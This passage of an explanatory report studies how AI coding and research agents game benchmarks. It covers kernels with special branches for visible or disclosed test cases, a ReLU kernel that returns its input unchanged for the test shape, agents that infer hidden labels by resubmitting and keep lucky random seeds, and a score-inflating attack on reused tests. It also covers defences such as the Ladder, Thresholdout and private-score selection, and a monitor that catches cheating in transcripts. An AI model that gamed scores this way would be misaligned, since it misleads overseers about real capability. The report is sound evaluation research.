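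A kernel can be tuned to the visible cases without any suspicious branch. On a task that multiplies binary numbers without carrying, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine to look up partial results in a table of 16 entries. In the visible configurations, each copy of the kernel uses the routine three times, and the new version was 2.10 times as fast. The hidden configuration uses it 15 times, so the tables no longer fit in the processor's fastest storage, and the speed fell to 0.34 times that of the starting kernel. The answers were still correct, and the code contained no special case for the benchmark.

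Two other kernels gave wrong answers because of code that no visible test had run. One task needed arithmetic with either of two prime numbers, and the visible configurations used only the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code for both, but a constant of about nine billion in the code for the second was off by 5. Its kernel was 36.5 times as fast on the visible configurations but gave wrong answers on the hidden one. GPT-5.5 got the constant right, and its kernel was 27.2 times as fast on the hidden configuration.

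The other wrong kernel, by Claude Opus 4.7, drew random samples in several dimensions. It had versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and used the 32-dimension version for everything else, so its samples for the hidden case of 24 dimensions were badly wrong. GPT-5.5 had added a version for 24 and passed. That number would have been easy to guess, since it is halfway between 16 and 32.

Three kernels took a general approach that was overfitted to the visible data. One task was to add points on a curve into thousands of buckets. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave each bucket a single worker, which was efficient when the points were spread evenly, as in the visible data. In the hidden data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, so one worker had to process them all in sequence, and the speed-up fell from 6.87 to 1.02. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* describes a cruder form of the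 same problem, in which kernels replaced a complicated function with a straight line or a constant fitted to the benchmark's input.

The last two of the 16 were the harmless cases in which the hidden configuration was already close to the hardware's limit.

Some of the 37 successes also relied on knowing the hidden test. Three of the cryptography task descriptions accidentally identified the hidden configuration. One stated that the hidden test used SHAKE128, a standard hash function, and gave its exact settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a branch that checked for those settings, and its kernel was 10.4 times as fast on the visible configurations and 15.7 times as fast on the hidden one. Four winning kernels contained such branches, and all four passed.

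### Is a tuned branch gaming?

Many programmers would consider a fast path for a common input size good engineering. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes this view. Its hidden tests keep the input's size and shape and change only its values, multiplying them by 3, 0.01 or −1.

One of the kernels they caught was for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. This kernel passed the standard test with a 374-fold speed-up but failed on the negated inputs.

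A hidden test with a new shape would have missed this trick, because the kernel computed ReLU correctly for every other shape. New values alone would not have exposed the kernel that failed in 24 dimensions. An engineer who needs a general program therefore has to vary both the shapes and the values.

Whether a branch for d = 2 is a fault depends on which values of d the kernel will be given. If d is always 2, the speed-up of 8.14 is real and the slow general loop never runs. Gallego's task required a kernel that handles any d, so the branch defeated the purpose of that test. Before the search starts, the engineer should state which configurations matter and choose the hidden ones from among them.

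### What happened when the disclosure was removed

Gallego reran the three affected tasks with each model to find out whether the disclosed settings had caused the special branches. The task description identified the hidden configuration in one set of runs but not in the other. The table gives the speed-up on the hidden configuration and marks the kernels with a branch written for it.

| Task | Model | Disclosed | Removed |
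|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak hashing | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.03 | 15.95 |
| Keccak hashing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.30 (branch) | 11.01 |
| Keccak hashing | GPT-5.5 | 10.49 (branch) | 10.53 |
| Kyber transform | Claude Opus 4.7 | Wrong answers | 2.29 |
| Kyber transform | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| Kyber transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.31 (branch) | 0.68 |
| WOTS hash chain | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.43 | 16.82 |
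| WOTS hash chain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.33 (branch) | 20.32 |
| WOTS hash chain | GPT-5.5 | 20.90 | 20.79 (branch) |

The disclosed runs produced four special branches, and none appeared once the description no longer revealed the answer. The pass rate barely changed, from seven of nine to eight of nine. The kernels did well on the hashing tasks in both sets of runs, so the special branches had been unnecessary.

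The Kyber task is different because its hidden configuration changes the arithmetic. The visible configurations take remainders after division by 3,329, but the hidden one divides by 8,380,417. GPT-5.5 passed only when it could write a routine for the second number. Gallego concludes that the disclosure had been hiding a failure to generalise. The code supports this, but the other two models went from failing to passing on the same task. With only one run in each cell, chance may explain part of the change.

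Even with the disclosure removed, GPT-5.5 anticipated the hidden case in the WOTS task. Its kernel had branches for several output widths, including the hidden one of 32 bytes, which is the usual width in a published signature scheme. GPT-5.5 had tuned every branch, so the kernel performed well at all these widths and deserved to pass. But a kernel with only one well-tuned branch could also have passed if that branch happened to be the one for 32 bytes.

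### How reliable is the 30% figure?

The failure rate depends on what counts as gaming. The nine kernels tuned to visible configurations make up 17% of the 53 wins. Adding the two with wrong answers gives 21%, and adding the three overfitted ones gives 26%. The total reaches 30% only if it also includes the two harmless cases. Including the four kernels with disclosed answers would raise it further, although most of them would probably have passed without those answers.

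These classifications involve judgement. Claude Fable 5 made them, citing specific code or measurements each time, and Gallego reviewed them. A second model-based grader, which could not see the first grades, agreed on the exact category for 15 of 21 kernels and on whether a kernel was gamed or harmless for 18 of them.

Whether a program passes also depends on the pass mark. On the bucket task, Claude Opus 4.7's kernel counts as a success because it was 1.18 times as fast on the hidden data, but it had been 8.36 times as fast on the visible data.

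All the results come from one chip and one kind of program. Each model attempted each task once, usually for 10 to 15 rounds, although one task had 25. Even if the 53 wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 44%. Gallego repeated three of Claude Opus 4.7's runs, with mixed results:

- On sumcheck, the new kernel had no branch for d = 2. It had instead tuned the arithmetic for the visible prime number, and the hidden speed-up was 0.89, almost the same as before.
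- On multiplication without carrying, none of the ten new candidates beat the starting kernel, so there was no win to test.
- On the WOTS task, the new kernel was 17.6 times as fast on both the visible and hidden configurations, much like the original.

The particular trick therefore varies from run to run, and so does whether there is a win at all.

The 70% of wins that did transfer include some large improvements, so pressure to raise the visible score does not always produce a narrow program. On a task that adds multiples of points on a curve, Claude Opus 4.7's kernel was 2.70 times as fast on the visible curve and 2.71 times as fast on a different, hidden one. The kernel read the curve's settings at run time and used the same code for every curve.

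### Choosing hidden cases

Gallego's main advice is to avoid hidden cases that a model could list in advance. Only a handful of moduli (the numbers used for taking remainders) are common in cryptographic standards, so a kernel can include a branch for each. If the hidden case is a size drawn at random from 100,000 equally likely values, a kernel with branches for ten of those values has a 1 in 10,000 chance of covering it.

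| What the hidden case changed | Could a model list the options? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus from a cryptographic standard | Yes | GPT-5.5 covered it when the description named it |
| Output width from a published scheme | Yes | GPT-5.5 covered it without being told |
| Grid side of 192 or 1,536, after visible powers of two | With difficulty | Exposed two kernels with branches for the visible sizes |
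| Spread of the data | No | Exposed kernels that relied on an even spread |
| Number of times the kernel uses a shared routine | Not from a menu of values | Exposed the kernel with no suspicious branch |

A program can't name the hidden case if its size is unpredictable, but it can still rely on general features of the visible data, such as an even spread. The engineer has to change those features as well.

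The hidden test should also measure speed. Only two of the 16 failed kernels gave wrong answers, so a test of correctness alone would have passed the other 14, including the one that ran at 0.23 times the starting speed.

Searching the code for branches that mention particular settings takes little effort and is worth doing first, but it would have missed the 0.34 case. Rules in the prompt are an even weaker defence. The sumcheck description prohibited hard-coding configuration values as constants, and the winning kernel complied by reading d at run time, but then branched on its value.

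Gallego recommends reporting why each kernel failed. An overfitted strategy needs more varied visible data, a wrong constant needs a test that runs the code that existing tests miss, and a harmless failure needs no repair.

Many kernel benchmarks lack even the simplest of these checks. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that these benchmarks test each operation at one fixed shape. KernelBench, for example, draws five random inputs, all of the same shape. When the researchers varied the shapes, their checker caught all nine kernels with planted faults and passed all 15 correct ones.

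Some recent loops test other shapes during the search. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system in which more than a thousand Claude Opus 5.5 sessions write kernels for 235 tasks. When a kernel becomes the new best for its task, the system normally tests it on sizes outside the benchmark and on extreme inputs. It tested 94.9% of new bests this way, which required checking only 2.6% of all candidates. Of the new bests it tested, 95.9% passed and 1.8% definitely failed.

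This check mainly tests correctness, so a kernel that gives right answers but runs slowly on other sizes can pass it. The 1.8% is therefore not comparable with Gallego's 30%. Gallego's rate of wrong answers, two in 53 or about 4%, is a closer comparison.

In one task, the check rejected a kernel that was 5.73 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline, because its rounding errors grew too large on some of the extra sizes. Two corrections reduced the speed-up to 4.17, but the search continued from the corrected kernel and eventually reached 15.20. However, the model directing the search also receives a report when a new best kernel fails the check, so the extra tests are no longer fully separate from the search.

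## How often can a hidden test be reused?

A hidden test that runs once, after the search has ended, gives the proposer no information. If the loop runs the test every round and reports the score, each score reveals something about the test.

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an agent's answers score 81.2%. The agent changes only its answer to question 17, from "no" to "yes", and submits again. The score rises to 81.3% if the correct answer is "yes" and falls to 81.1% if it is "no". The agent can learn every answer this way with 1,001 submissions. Changing many answers at once could reduce that number, but a score with 1,001 possible values carries at most about ten bits of information, so even a perfect scheme would need about 100 submissions.

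### How far can reuse inflate a score?

Gallego gives a bound for a loop that scores every candidate on the same N test cases, drawn at random from all the cases that matter. A candidate's true score is its average over all those cases, and its measured score is its average over the N in the test. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)).

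- B is the range of possible scores on one case. It is 1 if a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.
- k is the number of bits of feedback that the proposer receives during the whole search. Being told "kept" or "dropped" is one bit per round.
- β is the chance of failure that the engineer accepts, such as 0.05.
- N is the number of test cases, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof has three steps.

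1. The first candidate cannot depend on feedback. After one bit of feedback there are two possible second candidates, after two bits there are four possible third candidates, and so on. Together they form a tree of at most 2^(k+1) candidates. The test cases determine which path the search takes through the tree, but not which candidates are in it.
2. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how lucky a candidate can be if it was fixed before anyone drew the test cases. The chance that its measured score is too high by more than r is at most e^(−2Nr²/B²). With the r above, this equals β/2^(k+1).
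3. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one candidate in the tree is this lucky is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is β. The real search only visits candidates in the tree, so the guarantee covers all of them.

Nothing in the proof depends on how clever or honest the proposer is.

Gallego applies the formula to the visible configurations in the kernel experiments. With three configurations, ten rounds, one bit per round and β = 0.05, r is about 1.33B. A bound that large is useless, because no score can be wrong by more than B. The real loop also reported three speeds per round as 64-bit numbers, which makes k = 1,920 and r about 14.9B. Reducing r to 0.1B would take about 530 configurations if the loop reported one bit per round, or about 67,000 if it reported 1,920 bits in total. The second figure assumes that the loop doesn't report a separate speed for each added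 configuration. If it did, k would grow as fast as N, and r would stay near 14.9B however many configurations the engineer added.

If the engineer reports the sorting routine's result on the hidden lists for 100 rounds, the formula gives these margins for the share of lists sorted correctly, again with β = 0.05.

| Hidden lists | Loop reports only "kept" or "dropped" | Loop reports the exact number passed |
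|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 points | 59 points |
| 10,000 | 6 points | 22 points |
| 100,000 | 2 points | 8 points |

These are worst-case margins. Most searches will inflate the score by much less, but the engineer can't tell from the score alone whether a particular search did.

### An attack that comes close to the bound

Gallego also proves that the bound can't be much tighter without further assumptions, by describing a proposer that inflates its score at nearly the maximum rate with one bit of feedback per round.

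Suppose the hidden score measures speed, and the first number in a list is equally likely to end in any digit. The proposer submits a routine that is slightly faster on lists whose first number ends in 0 and slower by the same amount on lists where it ends in 1. Its average speed over all possible lists is unchanged, but one of the two endings will probably be more common in the hidden test by chance. If the new routine scores higher than the original, 0 is more common, and if it scores lower, 1 is. The proposer repeats this for 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, then combines the results into a routine that is faster on the more common ending in each pair and slower on the other. This routine's hidden score is higher than the original's, although its true score is the same.

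In Gallego's simulation with 48 test cases, 12 groups and the largest speed differences the theory allows, six comparisons raised the score by an average of about 14 points out of 100.

Drawing the hidden cases from a very large range makes them harder to guess but doesn't protect a reused test from this attack. Although a program can't name thousands of possible list lengths, it can separate short lists from long ones. In Gallego's simulation of a test with 25,600 equally likely values and 50 bits of feedback, grouping the values into ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as naming individual values.

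### The Ladder

The engineer can reduce the leak by reporting less. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a method for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their scores. With a step of one percentage point, the method works as follows.

1. The evaluator remembers the best score reported so far, say 81%.
2. It scores the next submission on the hidden data but doesn't report the result yet.
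3. If the new score beats the old best by more than one point, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest point, reports it and stores it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, it reports 81% again.

The agent that changed its answer to question 17 would see 81% both times, whichever answer was right.

A score can rise by a full point only about 100 times, so a short list of improvements describes everything the evaluator has reported, and the tree of possible candidates is much smaller. After t submissions scored on n hidden cases, the error in the Ladder's best reported score is at most of the order of (log(tn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can push the error up to the order of √(t/n). A thousandfold increase in submissions would multiply that error by about 32 but barely change the Ladder's bound.

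The drawback is less useful feedback. A candidate that improves the score by 0.3 points looks the same as one that ruins it, so a search that progresses in small steps gets little guidance. The guarantee also covers only the best score, not every submission's score. Because the guaranteed error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of hidden cases, halving it takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times for an ordinary one-off test.

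Choosing the step is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. This version reports an improvement only if the gain exceeds the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best earlier one. They describe this rule as primarily heuristic.

The researchers tested the Ladder with a simple attack on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. By a rough calculation, 400 submissions are enough to get about 57% of the hidden labels right, even if the attacker knows nothing about the subject. The attack strongly inflated the score on an ordinary leaderboard but biased the Ladder's score only slightly, even after the researchers adapted the attack to it. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle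 competition where there was little overfitting to prevent. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as the original ones, so it did little harm there.

Running many agents in parallel weakens the protection if each has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if a participant has M accounts, keeping the error to ε takes about M/ε³ hidden cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nine agents that share their findings would need about nine times as many cases as one, so it's better to give the whole team a single Ladder.

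*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) adapts the method for AI agents that do machine-learning research. The evaluator replies only "improved" or "not improved", and the search stops after a fixed number of improvements. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of replies, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ possible without the limit on improvements. On 5,000 hidden cases, the guaranteed margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. This version has no minimum step, so it could still reveal the answer to question 17, but 50 replies can reveal at most 50 of the 5,000 answers.

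### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced Thresholdout, a method that compares the hidden score with one that the proposer can already compute. The method needs a visible data set and a hidden one from the same source.

1. The evaluator scores the candidate on both sets.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as four percentage points, plus some random noise.
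3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the visible score. The proposer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, the candidate has probably overfitted the visible data. The evaluator returns the hidden score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect an answer. The agent would therefore learn very little about a record's label by changing its prediction for that record.

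With high probability, every answer is within a chosen error τ of the true score, as long as the number of overfitted candidates stays within the budget. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden cases, because a question counts against the budget only when the two scores disagree.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 visible and 10,000 hidden records with 10,000 random attributes each. The labels were coin flips, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label on both sets and combined them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the reused hidden set. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried information about the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier with Thresholdout.

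The formal guarantee is much less practical than the experiment suggests. Taken literally, the theorem requires about 14 million hidden cases to answer 100 questions to within ten percentage points, with a budget of ten and a 5% chance of failure. A fresh test for each question would take only about 41,000 cases in total. Thresholdout needs fewer cases than fresh tests only when there are far more questions, perhaps a million. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires.

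Thresholdout also works poorly when the hidden tests differ in kind from the visible ones, as SpecBench's tests of combined features do. A program that doesn't game the visible tests would still score lower on the hidden ones, and that difference would use up the budget.

### Why public leaderboards have held up

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examines 120 Kaggle competitions for the damage that years of test reuse should cause. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, while the private part decides the final ranking. A submission that had overfitted the public part should do worse on the private one.

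Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting from repeated submissions. Public and private scores stayed close even in competitions with tens of thousands of submissions, one of which had more than 35,000. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, the typical gap was at most about one percentage point. The five competitions with unusually large gaps had very small test sets, data from only a few people, or public and private parts that were not random halves of the same data. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

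*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar result for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. When a study tested existing ImageNet models on newly collected images, their ranking hardly changed.

Contestants have good reason not to fit the public scores too closely, because the private data decides who wins. Blum and Hardt offer another explanation. A contestant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder's rule, and so learns little from smaller differences. A self-improvement loop has neither safeguard if it keeps every change that raises the score it reports, however slightly.

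Results from automated search are mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines programs that automatically choose settings for machine-learning models. In about 40% of runs, the search ended up with settings that did worse on new data than ones it had already tried.

Bertran and colleagues tested agents based on Claude Opus on eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. The agents could not open the validation data, most validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and the prompt simply asked the agents to try a range of approaches. Agents given one-bit feedback found models at least as good as those found with full scores. If this holds elsewhere, an engineer can restrict feedback heavily with little loss in model quality.

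The researchers think reuse did little damage because successful strategies are short. To test this, they compressed an agent's recipe for training a language model into fewer and fewer tokens and gave it to new agents that had never seen the validation data. The new agents matched the original with 16 tokens, enough to name the main design choices, but not with eight. A 16-token recipe has room for few details about particular test examples.

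Agents were then given access to the validation data and told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result was more than 10% better on validation data than on untouched data. These gains disappeared when new agents worked from a short description. This check caught every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

Noise can also look like overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that enter past Kaggle competitions. In earlier work, choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That overstates the damage from reuse, because choosing by test score also rewards luck on the test. AIRA2 used the same data splits for every candidate, hid the labels and computed all scores centrally.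 Its average position rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, had caused most of the apparent overfitting.

The reassuring findings probably carry over to loops that resemble a large Kaggle competition, with thousands of randomly chosen hidden cases and candidates that are general methods. Tuning a kernel on three named configurations is very different, because one `if` statement can single out a case.

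### Anthropic's automated researchers

In the Anthropic study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem and let them query a hidden test as often as they liked. The problem was how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

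The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75.

The researchers removed all the correct labels from the agents' sandboxes. The agents could send predictions any number of times to a remote service that returned only the score. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a data set of chat preferences and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

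They also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- **Lucky seeds.** Agents trained the same method with many random seeds, which set the random choices made in training, and kept the one with the best score. In an extreme case, an agent used the winner to train the next generation of models and repeated the process.
- **Inferred labels.** Agents picked the five test examples they were least sure about, tried both answers for each and kept the one that scored higher, just as in the example of question 17.
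- **Dataset shortcuts.** In the maths task, which was to judge whether solutions were correct, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In the coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which of these groups were more often correct.
- **Running the code.** Agents also wrote and ran their own tests on the coding solutions, which told them whether the code worked without any help from the weak model.

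Wen and colleagues report that capping submissions suppressed gaming only when the cap was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully, but the same tricks still appeared.

A Ladder would have made inferring labels much harder and hidden small gains from lucky seeds. But it would not have stopped an agent from running code or choosing the most common answer, because neither requires information about the hidden labels. The shortcuts also worked on test questions the researchers took from other sources to catch methods that had learned only the quirks of the training data.

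Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. But the agents had used the test that produced the 0.97 score many times, so results on other data are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to maths and coding. They allowed changes to numerical settings but not to the methods themselves.

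| Method | Chat preferences, used in the search | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second | Not given | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

The best method scored 0.47 on coding, about half its score on the other tasks but still double what the human-tuned methods scored on coding. So the agents had found a useful method, but the chat score alone would have been a poor guide to how well it would work elsewhere.

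A trial at production scale was less successful. Wen and colleagues adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, and it gained only 0.5 points, within the noise. The method relies on the strong model's preferences between answers, and these were too weak in the new setting, so overfitting to the hidden test may not be the reason for the small gain. They had tried only one simple way of measuring the preferences and suspect that a better one might help.

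In a follow-up from August 2026, Anthropic had agents search for methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception, and tested the methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on these benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search. A monitoring model read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this caught most of the cheating, because current models tend to mention such attempts in their written reasoning. It warns that future models may not.

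## What happened when a self-improving agent was selected on private scores?

In Anthropic's experiment, the agents saw the score of every submission to the hidden test. An engineer can instead withhold those scores from the agent that does the work and use them only to decide which version of the agent to keep.

Suppose a loop evolves a research agent that writes sorting routines. The agent sees its routines' scores on ten public lists. When the agent finishes, the evaluator scores its chosen routine on ten private lists, and only this private score decides whether the loop keeps that version of the agent. A version whose routine stores the public answers may score 100 on the public lists, but it scores zero on the private lists and loses to a version whose routine sorts them and scores 4.

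Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this separation of visible and selection scores on a larger scale in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of AIDE, the tree-searching agent from the SpecBench experiments.

### Two loops and two scores

Each task in AIDE² has starting code, a public score, a private score and a budget in dollars. The three kinds of task are training machine-learning models, finding good heuristics for problems like those in programming contests, and improving the prompts and control code of other agents.

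1. In the inner loop, the research agent edits a task's code again and again, guided by the public score, until it has spent the budget. It then returns one solution of its own choosing.
2. The evaluator scores that solution on private data. The average private score over all tasks is the agent's grade.
3. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the incumbent.
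4. The rewritten agent goes through steps 1 and 2. If its grade beats the incumbent's, it becomes the new incumbent.
5. The outer loop returns to step 3.

The research agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7. Neither model changed during the run, and every research agent had the same budget, so a rewrite could not raise its grade by using more computation.

The research agent never receives a private score, so it can't tune a solution to the private data. It can still overfit the public data, but a rewrite of the agent that only makes it better at overfitting won't raise the private score, which the outer loop uses for selection. Separating the scores does not help when both share a flaw. For example, if the evaluator accepts an empty list as a correctly sorted output, it will accept one for the private inputs too.

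### Eight days and 99 rewrites

The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, had a grade of 0.749 on the same tasks. The loop accepted two rewrites in one further run and four in another.

The rise of 0.075 probably overstates the improvement, because the loop kept the highest of many noisy grades. Results on tasks not used for selection are better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent, the incumbents from steps 47 and 85, and the human-engineered agent on four outside benchmarks. MLE-Bench uses past Kaggle competitions, FML-Bench uses research code from several areas of machine learning, and the WeatherBench 2 task is to improve a physics-based weather forecast. Higher scores are better, and the margins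 are one standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Step 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-engineered agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

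Both evolved agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so the loop had found real improvements. The comparison with the human-engineered agent is less clear. The step-85 agent had a large lead on ALE-Bench, but the human-engineered agent did no better there than the starting agent. The step-85 agent's leads on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench were about one standard error or less, and WeatherBench 2 is a single task that each agent attempted three times.

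Much of the improvement probably came from ordinary engineering. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put its whole history into most prompts. The step-85 agent switches between five strategies and reads a short summary instead of the whole history. The summary made its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run on ALE-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget pays for more attempts.

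Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent is better at improving agents. They started six new 50-step runs from the step-47 agent. The average final grade was 0.780 in the three runs where the step-47 agent did the rewriting and 0.782 in the three where the human-engineered agent did. The runs rewritten by the step-47 agent reached their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but the researchers consider three runs per agent too few to settle the question.

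All five authors work for Weco, which has a commercial interest in this result, as it did in SpecBench. However, the human-engineered agent that AIDE² had to beat is also a Weco product.

### Did the evolved agents game less?

Srikanth and colleagues then measured gaming on KernelBench, whose tasks were not used for selection. As in Weco's earlier KernelBench study, each agent could time its programs only in isolation. The researchers then used the programs to train whole AI models, which gave 38 combinations of program and model. They counted a combination as gaming if the program was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of that speed-up there.

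The starting agent gamed the score in 21 of the 38 cases (55%), the step-47 agent in 15 (39%) and the step-85 agent in 12 (32%). The human-engineered agent did so in 15.

A fall from 21 to 12 is suggestive but not conclusive. If the cases were independent and the two agents equally prone to gaming, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. All the agents worked on the same 38 cases, so a case-by-case comparison could give a firmer answer, but the paper reports only totals. Some cases may also be closely related, since different AI models share many operations, and that would weaken the evidence. The three-case difference between the step-85 agent and the human-engineered one could easily be due to chance.

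The figures have also changed since Weco's first announcement in July. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's blog post about that announcement, gives rates of 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the step-85 agent and 42% for the human-engineered one. If these rates also covered 38 cases, they correspond to 24, 13 and 16 cases.

An agent could have a lower gaming rate just because it produced fewer fast programs, since a program that gains less than 2% in isolation can't count as gaming. The paper does not report how many programs gained at least 2%. The measure may also count real speed-ups of minor operations as gaming, as in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*.

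### Did the separation cause the fall?

Noqta attributes the fall entirely to the split between public and private scores, but Srikanth and colleagues say they can't tell from their measurements which rewrites caused the fall.

To test the explanation, the researchers would have to run the same outer loop twice, selecting on private scores in one run and public scores in the other, and compare gaming in the resulting agents. They report no run selected on public scores in the main text or the appendices.

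An appendix reports that about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent's public score. A loop that selected on public scores might have accepted them. But this doesn't show that they gamed anything, because noise would produce the same pattern. The incumbent was selected for its high private grade, which probably included some luck, but its public score wasn't inflated in this way. A rewrite of equal quality would therefore beat the incumbent more often on the public score than on the private one.

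A simpler explanation for the fall is that every code-writing prompt in the step-85 agent now includes a reminder that a private test will score the solution and that robust approaches are better. An engineer could add this reminder to any agent without using a second score. Selection on private scores may still have helped, because an instruction that lowers public scores and raises private ones would survive only under that rule. Running the step-85 agent without the reminder would show how much it matters. Another new safeguard, a penalty for solutions with unusually high scores, can be ruled out as an explanation because it never changed which solution the agent selected when the researchers replayed it over the runs on the outside benchmarks.

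*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) compares selection with and without held-out tasks, the kind of comparison that AIDE² lacks, though it measures success rather than gaming. Its loop evolves an agent for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. When the loop selected on the same tasks that it used for evolution, the agent scored 100% on those tasks but 66.7% on the final test. Selecting on held-out tasks avoided the inflated score but raised the final test result only slightly, to 67.3%. A standard agent without evolution scored 63.6%.

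### Private from whom?

AIDE² hid the private scores from the research agent but not from the outer agent, which read the grade of every earlier version before writing the next one. The loop reused the same private data for up to 99 rewrites, and Gallego's bound shows that the possible score inflation grows with every grade reported. For example, the outer agent could find by trial and error that a certain setting suits the private tests of one task, and write that setting into the research agent's code.

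Other experiments suggest that this risk is real and depends on how much the proposer sees. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) evolved the code around a model that answers questions about videos. The average gap between validation and held-out accuracy was 2.0 percentage points with the least feedback, 2.9 when the proposer also saw records of the runs, and 3.2 when it saw images as well. Hand-written code had no gap. Proposers that could read the validation questions also quoted them in their code more often than expected by chance.

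In a more extreme case, from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on only 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, the prediction error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01 on the six models used for validation. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent could see the six models' results, which made overfitting much easier than it was for AIDE²'s outer agent.

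In AIDE², the gains on outside benchmarks rule out the worst case, in which only the private grade rises. They are less reassuring about the later rewrites. The grade rose twice more after step 47, but only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose with it, while the other three scores barely moved.

### The patched scoring script

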